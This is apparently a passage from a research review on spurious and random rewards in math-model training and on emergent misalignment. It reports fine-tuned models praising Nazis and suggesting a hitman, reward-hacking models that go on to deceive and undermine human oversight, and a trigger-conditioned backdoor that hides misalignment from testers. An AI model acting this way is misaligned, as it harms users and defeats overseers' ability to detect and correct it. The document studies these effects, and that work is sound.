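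Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems, while Llama did so for 2.4%. Neither model could complete any of the 100 newer problems in LiveMathBench. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's earlier training data almost certainly included many MATH-500 problems.

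To test whether random rewards would still work without contamination, the researchers generated new arithmetic problems, such as long chains of fractions and powers. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly damaged the model's ability. The researchers concluded that contamination was the main reason for the gains on MATH-500.

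Results from AIME, a competition with new questions each year, support the same conclusion. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points on the 2024 questions, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 questions, which are newer than the model's training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. When given the first 60% of each question, the model could reproduce the remainder for six of the 30 questions from 2024 but for none from 2025.

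The arithmetic experiment does not prove that all of the gain on MATH-500 came from memory. Competition problems can be solved in different ways, and random rewards may have led the model to use its best method more often. Long calculations can be done in fewer ways, so there may have been no better method to reinforce. Shao and colleagues also report that the model remained accurate when the numbers in familiar problems changed, which it couldn't have done by repeating memorised answers.

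### How training might bring out a stored answer

Contamination alone doesn't explain why a model would need training to produce answers it had already memorised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that faulty rewards activate memories the model was not using.

Yan and colleagues' first piece of evidence is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of four means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. They measured perplexity on MATH-500 at several points during training with wrong-answer rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's perplexity fell on the correct answers but rose on the full text, including the problems. For Llama and OLMo models, both rose. This fits the idea that Qwen was getting better at recalling answers but worse at modelling language in general.

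Yan and colleagues then looked for where in the network this happened. A language model processes text in a series of layers, so they copied internal values from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and checked how many of the newly right answers returned. The effect was strong up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They infer that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of a stored answer. But copying values from earlier layers also worked well, so the exact location is less certain than they suggest. They got more direct evidence by turning the activity of particular units up or down, which raised or lowered the model's scores on the contaminated tests.

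The main weakness is that they treated a problem as memorised if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This would also count problems the model solved because it had started to write code or to present its answers properly. They also cited a second test, MinervaMath, as an example of contamination because its scores had changed so much. Yet in the completion check described in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one of that test's 272 problems when given the first 60% of each.

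Yan and colleagues attribute only some of the gains to memory. Scores on LiveMathBench also rose slightly, and the same problems improved whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. The researchers think the model had learned to set out its solutions in the expected way and use abilities it already had.

### Two versions of OLMo with the same rewards

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains that leaked test problems cannot easily explain. They used newly generated problems and two published checkpoints, or copies saved during training, of the model OLMo 2. One came from the end of pre-training and the other from slightly later, after another five billion tokens of mid-training, a stage that uses smaller amounts of carefully chosen text, some of it aimed at particular tasks.

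The researchers had each checkpoint generate a set of answers, assigned random rewards to them, and trained both checkpoints on both sets, so each comparison used the same answers and rewards for both checkpoints. They repeated each combination 16 times, with 500 updates per run. The last column of the table is calculated from the published averages and best scores.

| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Score before | Best score after | Average gain | Average gain without the best run |
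|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 | 11.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more on average in both comparisons. This is a problem for at least the simplest form of Chen and colleagues' explanation. They attribute a strong model's success to the small number of wrong answers that random rewards reinforce, but here that number was the same for both checkpoints. Initial strength could still matter in some other way, because the later checkpoint was also stronger at the start.

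### What the best of 16 runs can show

The rise from 13.5% to 80% comes from a single run. An average gain of 4.5 points over 16 runs adds up to 72 points, and that one run contributed 66.5 of them. The other 15 gained only about 0.4 points each on average, so without that run the two checkpoints barely differ on the first set of answers.

The second set is much better evidence. When both checkpoints trained on the later one's answers, the later checkpoint gained 11.7 points on average even without its best run, compared with 2.3 for the earlier one. So the difference between the checkpoints does not depend on one lucky run, although the 80% figure does.

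Rare, large jumps in scores can make experiments seem to contradict each other. Suppose one run in 16 improves dramatically and the rest hardly change. Researchers who train a model once have about a 6% chance of seeing the jump, while those who train it 16 times have a 64% chance of seeing at least one. The first group would probably report that random rewards do nothing, and the second could report a very large gain as its best result. This may partly explain why Shao and colleagues found little benefit for OLMo 2, though they also used different problems and a different version of the model. Similarly, finding "no reliable gain" on new problems does not rule out an occasional large one.

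Part of the best run's lead is always due to luck in the test. The scores in Mao and colleagues' experiment are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a test of 200 questions. If a model's true accuracy stayed at 13.5%, the best score from 16 such tests would typically be about 18%. A score of 80% is far above that, so the model in that run had really become much better at these problems.

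Picking the best run also brings correct answers back into the experiment. The random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, but finding the best run requires the answer key. Similarly, finding the few random program edits that repaired bugs required the hidden tests. Still, choosing one run out of 16 conveys at most four bits of information, equivalent to four yes-or-no answers. That is far too little to teach a model arithmetic, so most of what the successful run used must already have been in the model.

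### Random rewards as a probe

This is why Mao and colleagues propose using random rewards to find out what a model could do with further training. Researchers often look for hidden knowledge by training a small program, called a probe, to read a property from a model's internal values. They train the probe with correct labels, so a good result may mean only that it has learned the task from those labels. Random rewards avoid this problem, as long as nobody uses the answer key to choose which run to report.

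Mao and colleagues use "reachability" to mean how much a model can improve with a given kind and amount of training. They formally define it using the expected score over the randomness of training, so the average over many runs matters more than the best run, although their most prominent examples are best runs.

A model's current score can be a poor guide to the score it can reach with training. Two OLMo checkpoints each solved 3.5% of a set of newly generated arithmetic problems. After training with correct rewards, the best run of one reached 8.5%, while the best run of the other reached 55%.

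The researchers describe three stages in OLMo 2's training. Early in pre-training, even correct rewards hardly helped. Later, correct rewards worked but random ones had little effect. Once mid-training began, random rewards also produced large gains in some runs. The checkpoints fell into a similar order when the researchers used supervised fine-tuning, which uses no rewards, so the pattern probably does not depend on clipping or any other detail of GRPO.

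### A mathematics instruction without any mathematics

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training problems with two kinds of meaningless prompt. They started with an OLMo 2 checkpoint that had completed 50 billion tokens of mid-training and solved 20.5% of the test problems, and trained it on these prompts with random rewards.

Both kinds contained randomly chosen tokens in place of a problem. The first kept an instruction to solve the mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the final answer on a separate line. The second consisted only of random tokens. The researchers ran each version 32 times and tested the model on real problems.

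The best run with the instruction finished at 68.5%, while scores in the runs without it stayed between 14.5% and 23% throughout. The same pattern appeared with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

In at least one run, the model had therefore become much better at mathematics without seeing a mathematics problem or being told which answers were right. The instruction apparently led it to write in the style of a worked solution, and random rewards sometimes strengthened a useful version of that style. Memorised test questions cannot explain this, because the prompts contained no questions. However, picking the best of 32 runs favours a high score even more than picking the best of 16, and it does not show how often the instruction helped. The comparison with the version without the instruction is still informative, because the researchers gave that version just as many runs.

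### What kind of improvement it was

Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement seems to have come from existing ability that the original prompt had not brought out. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that adding meaningless filler text, the kind designers use to test page layouts, to the prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the standard prompt, without any training. That gain was nearly as large as the 21.4 points from random rewards.

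*Reasoning or Memorization?* reached a similar conclusion in a different way. The model did badly on problems placed inside Alibaba's official chat template, a standard layout for conversations. Most of the apparent gain from training only brought the score back to what the untrained model could achieve without the template. Models that had already been through reinforcement learning gained little from random rewards, as expected if the earlier training had already brought out the available ability.

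The model had also memorized many of the test problems, which contributed to the gain. The two explanations are compatible because a better prompt or a more suitable style of answer could make both reasoning and recall easier. These experiments do not show how many of the 21.4 points came from each.

There is little evidence that random rewards taught Qwen2.5-Math-7B a new skill. On the newly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards raised its performance above the researchers' estimate of the best the untrained model could do. The original study's summary, as revised in February 2026, says that gains like those from random rewards can occur without any real improvement in capability. Shao and colleagues advise others to test their methods on several families of models.

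The best OLMo 2 runs, by contrast, solved new problems far more often than the model had before, so their higher scores were real and useful. But the ability probably came from pre-training and mid-training, and the random rewards made it easier for the model to use. A developer could not rely on this method, because most runs on the earlier checkpoint's answers barely improved, and only a test with correct answers could identify the exception.

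A broken verifier is harder to notice when random rewards can also raise scores. If a fault had replaced correct rewards with coin tosses during the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the MATH-500 score would still have risen by about 21 points, and the developers might have concluded that their training method worked. They could have detected the fault from the average reward, which would have stayed near 0.5 however much the model changed. The conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends running a comparison with meaningless rewards. If a new method does no better than that comparison, its developers cannot credit the gain to the information in their rewards.

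## Flawed code as training data that changed a model's conduct

Random rewards improved some models mainly by bringing out abilities they already had, and training can bring out bad conduct in a similar way. *Emergent Misalignment*, a preprint released in February 2025, describes training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis, claimed that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice in response to harmless questions. A fuller account by Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, appeared in Nature in January 2026.

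### Six thousand insecure answers

The researchers used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialised dataset. Their dataset had 6,000 examples, each pairing a user's request for simple code with a reply consisting only of code with a security hole. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file. The code in the reply copies the file, then lets everyone on the computer read, change and run the copy. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), nothing in the data marked the code as unsafe.

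After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks, as the researchers had expected. They then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, the model suggested in one answer that she hire a hitman.

A separate copy of GPT-4o gave each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for how well it fitted human values and one for coherence. The researchers discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for values. By this measure, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time and the original model never did. Most of the fine-tuned model's answers were still acceptable, whereas the flipped sign in OpenAI's 2019 run had turned nearly all of that model's output into text the labellers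 disliked.

Stronger models were affected more. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, but in the paper's supplement, GPT-4o-mini gave almost none and GPT-3.5 very few. General ability therefore does not protect a model against this kind of damage, and may make it worse.

### The same code at the user's request

Comparisons with other models help show what caused the change. Models that Betley and colleagues trained on secure code gave essentially no misaligned answers. "Jailbroken" models, which had learned to comply with harmful requests, did so without becoming hostile in general, while the insecure-code models still refused most openly harmful requests.

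The most informative comparison kept the insecure code and changed only the request, so that the user asked for code with security holes for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class about security. Evans, who supervised the project, says in his 2025 talk *Emergent Misalignment* that this version produced basically no misalignment.

Flawed code alone therefore isn't enough to produce the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention the replies seem to show. Unsafe code looks malicious when given to a beginner who asked for ordinary code, but helpful when given to a teacher who asked for unsafe code.

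### Why ordinary software has no close parallel

The training program worked as written, making the model more likely to produce replies like the ones in the examples. Nobody ran the insecure code during training, so its security holes could not cause harm in the usual way. The holes were also deliberate, so the experiment contained no bug in the sense used here. A developer who collected such code by accident would have an error in the data.

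Bad data can cause errors in conventional software too. If a tax program has a wrong rate in one of its tables, it miscalculates every tax that depends on that rate. But a programmer can trace the rate through the code to each affected result, and the parts of the program that don't use it are unaffected. A compiler that translates insecure source code produces an insecure program, but the compiler itself doesn't change.

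GPT-4o, by contrast, uses the same weights to write code, give advice and answer questions about its wishes, so training on one task can affect the others. The 6,000 training examples contained security holes but no mention of Nazis, husbands or ruling the world.

### Whether researchers expected it

The researchers found the effect by chance, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. Before publishing, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising each result would be on a long list of possible experimental results, which mixed the real ones with other plausible ones. People found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans, according to a statement from the team quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025).

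Mixing real and invented results was a good precaution, because people who already know a result tend to think they would have predicted it. Rating surprise is still a weaker test than forecasting, because people were shown the possible results and didn't have to come up with them. The researchers add in the paper's supplement that, as far as they know, no one had predicted this kind of behaviour.

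One of Nature's referees later argued that earlier work made the effect easy to explain. That may be true, but judging by the survey, few people would have offered that explanation beforehand.

### Why training might favour a bad character

Evans explains the effect by considering what kind of assistant would write such replies. An ordinary helpful assistant would rarely give a beginner unsafe code without a warning, but a malicious one often would. Training adjusts the model to make the training examples more likely, and making the assistant slightly more malicious does this.

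A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this also explains the version with requested code. Suppose a model answers as a helpful character with probability 99.9% and as a malicious one with probability 0.1%. When a user asks for ordinary code, the helpful character writes insecure code 2% of the time and the malicious one 80% of the time. By the usual rule for updating probabilities, a single insecure reply multiplies the odds of the malicious character by

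80% / 2% = 40.

A second reply multiplies the odds by 40 again, which raises the probability of the malicious character to about 62%. If the user asks for insecure code, both characters might provide it 95% of the time. Each example then multiplies the odds by 1, so the probability stays at 0.1% however many examples there are. Training adjusts weights and does not perform this calculation, so the numbers can't be used to predict how fast a model will change. They only illustrate why the same code can have such different effects.

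The calculation leaves out a third character, who writes insecure code but is helpful in every other way. This character would fit the examples just as well as the malicious one. Evans points out that nothing in the data discourages the broader change, because every example is bad and none shows the assistant behaving well on another subject.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code only if a particular trigger appeared in the request. The model then gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have thought the model was fine. Training examples of good conduct without the trigger had apparently confined the change to requests that contained it.

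Ordinary training seems to find the malicious character more easily than the narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to steer one fine-tuning run towards a narrower solution by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong case of a model that learned the task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes how Soligo and colleagues looked for narrower solutions by adding a KL penalty, the kind OpenAI used to keep GPT-2 close to its original behaviour.

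### Looking for the character inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for such characters in GPT-4o's internal values. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that split those values into 2.1 million separate patterns called features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as sarcasm.

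They first reproduced the effect with other data. They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning on the incorrect answers in any field made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and fine-tuning on the correct ones did not. When someone needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, such as telling people never to see a doctor.

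The researchers then compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. They "steered" the model with each feature by adding its pattern to the model's internal values while the model wrote. Ten features had a particularly strong effect on misalignment.

They call the strongest feature the "toxic persona". In ordinary web text, it is most active in quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comic villain, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them behave better. The increase in this feature's activity separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm.

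Choosing the best ten of 1,000 features makes them look somewhat more powerful than they are, just as the best of many training runs looks too good. However, the same features worked in models trained on quite different data, which luck would not explain.

Wang and colleagues provided separate evidence by using reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers, which made versions of OpenAI's o3-mini broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning on sample answers from a model with bad instructions might copy traces of those instructions, but a reward carries far less information than a sample answer does. In its written reasoning, one of the misaligned models referred to having a "bad boy" persona. Wang and colleagues conclude that the bad character is probably already in the model and easy to bring out.

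Later studies support this. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, examined four models with published weights. Steering with single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models almost to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant patterns before any harmful fine-tuning and compared them with random patterns of the same size. This is better evidence of a cause than patterns found only in a model that is already misaligned.

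### How little good data reversed the effect

The damage can be easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned from 6,000 insecure examples and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, and the researchers traced these to one ambiguous case. They give the total as 120 examples, although 35 steps of four would be 140. Either total is about 2% of the number of insecure examples.

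Retraining on correct health advice worked almost as well, reducing misaligned answers to 0.5% in the same number of steps. It mostly suppressed the general hostility, but this model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Some other kinds of bad behaviour also remained above their original levels after 180 steps.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question how quickly models really recover. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and sound financial advice, using pairs of answers to the same questions. At first, 40 examples of sound advice were enough to reduce misalignment sharply, and a second round of risky advice did not bring it back.

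The researchers then noticed that their good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the second round of bad advice made the model misaligned again, and they report that the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared. They tested only one model and used mainly one dataset, so this doesn't refute the result with GPT-4o, but it shows that the effect of a superficial difference between datasets can be mistaken for a lasting repair.

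Good examples mixed in from the start can also help. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but with code it didn't appear until 75% of the examples were bad. The toxic-persona feature became noticeably more active when 5% of the data was bad, while the ordinary tests still showed no misaligned answers. A developer who monitored that feature might get a warning before the model's behaviour changed.

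### From cheating on tests to wider conduct

Models can also learn bad habits by cheating successfully. In the earlier examples, exploiting a scoring error mostly damaged the task itself, with results such as wrong sums or useless programs. Wang and colleagues asked what else changes when a model learns to cheat on real coding problems.

The cheating models gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but in other tests they deceived people more, made more things up and were more likely to undermine human oversight. The toxic-persona feature was also more active than before.

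The spread was narrower than with bad advice, but other training data has produced a broader spread. Betley and colleagues cite a study by Taylor and colleagues in which models learned to exploit the scoring of harmless tasks and then became misaligned more generally. The studies suggest that how far cheating spreads depends on the training examples and the testers' questions.

The experiment with requested code suggests a possible remedy, which is to tell the model in its instructions that it may exploit the tests. Cheating would then no longer be a sign of a dishonest character, and training on it might do less harm to the model's other behavior. The scoring error would remain, and the model would still learn to cheat.

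### What the critics said

Nature's *Peer Review File* contains a long argument about how important the effect is. One referee thought the paper significant and recommended publication, but another still had substantial reservations after the revision.

The sceptical referee noted that the eight main questions showed the effect much more strongly than 48 others that the researchers had chosen in advance. On those 48, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time or less. The researchers replied with much higher rates for GPT-4.1 and pointed to two larger benchmarks on which the insecure-code models also did worse. They argued that the exact rate matters less than whether the effect exists, since a model that tells users to kill themselves is a serious problem even if it does so in only a few per cent of cases. That is a fair reply about safety, but the 20% figure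 is still not a reliable estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

The referee also doubted whether an AI judge could be trusted. The authors had tested the judge on answers from another model that they told to be either evil or helpful, and it could tell the two apart. They had also read some answers themselves and broadly agreed with the judge's scores, except for some failures they describe.

Incoherent answers also make the results harder to interpret, because an incoherent model may produce something nasty by accident. The coherence threshold removes the least coherent answers from the main results. But Wang and colleagues found that incorrect text written by people, rather than by another model, caused broad misalignment only when the trained model also became slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned from the start. Most of the clear results come from artificial data, so it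 is hard to tell how often errors that developers collect by accident would have the same effect.

The format of a question strongly affects how often these models give misaligned answers. Asking for answers in the form of Python code increased misalignment in all the insecure-code models, including some that had seemed normal. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 14,927 number sequences from a model that had been told to be evil. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Misaligned answers were most common when the questions had a format similar to the training examples. A developer who tests a model only with plain questions could therefore miss much of the misalignment.

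This dependence on form makes the effect look less like a complete change of character. It also complicates the paper's suggestion that safety training does not cause the effect. That suggestion rests on a test of models that had only been pre-trained, which were even more misaligned than ordinary assistants in the same test. Because these models answered everything with code, the researchers had to place each question inside a coding task. They advise caution about the numbers, since an answer can be both insecure code and a hostile remark.

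Earlier research had found that a single internal pattern largely controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. The sceptical referee thought narrow training might produce the effect simply by switching this pattern off, but that would not explain why the insecure-code models still refused most such requests. Rao and colleagues likewise saw little change on a standard test of harmful requests.

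The referee's objection to the idea that a model "perceives" an intention was stronger. A request that mentions a security class might just give the model a clear context for the insecure code, which keeps the habit from spreading to other subjects. The evidence on persona features makes the explanation based on characters more plausible, but the experiment with requested code is consistent with both explanations.

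Zhang and colleagues found that they could predict a model's detailed alignment scores after harmful fine-tuning from its internal values on the test questions, measured before the fine-tuning. This could help developers work out which questions are most at risk. Predicting from a set of insecure code that the model would start to express admiration for Hitler would be harder.

### Toxic text that made correction easier

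Bad data can also help, depending on when a model sees it and what happens next. Developers often remove abusive text from pre-training data so that their models won't imitate it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that this makes a model less likely to produce abuse but also worse at recognising it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether training a model on more abusive text makes it easier to correct. They trained small language models, each with about a billion weights, on C4, a filtered collection of web text, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant, raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and trained each version twice.

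They corrected the finished models in several ways, including steering and a prompt that asked for respectful answers. To steer a model, they found the 30 parts of the network that best distinguished toxic text from other text and shifted the values of those parts while the model wrote. An automatic tool rated the toxicity of the models' responses to two sets of prompts, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts, from 0 to 100. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

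| Pre-training data | Correction | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Prompt | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
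| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without correction, training on 4chan text made the model more toxic. With the same correction, a model trained on 4chan text was less toxic than the clean model every time. Toxicity after correction was lowest when 4chan text made up around 10% of the training data. Above that share, toxicity rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

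The lowest toxicity scores came with a much higher loss. At a loss of 3.23, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens, compared with 14 before steering. Comparing models with similar losses is fairer. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one both gave a loss of just under 2.9. At that loss, the 4chan model was much less toxic on Toxigen, at 8.2 against 19.8, but slightly more toxic on the other test. The 4chan model had a clearer advantage with weak steering, when it was less toxic on both tests than the clean model with medium steering and also had a lower loss.

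The benefit also depended on the method of correction. With direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, making 4chan text 10% of the training data reduced toxicity from 38.9 to 27.5 on Toxigen and from 29.7 to 13.0 on the other test. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the reductions were only about two points.

Li and colleagues think that a model needs enough examples of toxicity to represent it separately from other concepts. A network has more concepts to represent than its internal values have dimensions, so the patterns that represent them overlap. If toxicity is rare in the data, its pattern may overlap heavily with those of unrelated concepts, and suppressing it then disturbs them too. In a toy network with 12 patterns and four dimensions, the overlap fell as the researchers added examples of a rare pattern. In the larger models, simple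 classifiers also detected toxicity slightly more accurately after the models trained on 4chan text.

A test against deliberate attacks was less conclusive. The researchers used an automatic method to search for prompts that would make the models produce harmful text. With strong steering, 38.5% of 200 attempts succeeded against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one, a difference that could be due to chance. Without steering, about 80% succeeded against both.

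The models were tiny by current standards, and 10% is unlikely to be the best share for every model. The researchers added 4chan text without removing anything, so those models also trained on more text overall. The toxic text helped only because the researchers corrected the model afterwards, using examples that people had labelled as toxic or harmless.

The 4chan posts were used at the start of training, but the insecure code came at the end, with no correction after it. The code also appeared as the assistant's own replies, whereas the posts were a small part of a huge collection of text by many people. Wang and colleagues advise developers to take particular care over data used near the end of training. The toxic persona probably comes from the pre-training data, but the 4chan experiment suggests that removing every villain from that data could leave developers with a model whose bad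 behaviour is harder to detect and suppress.
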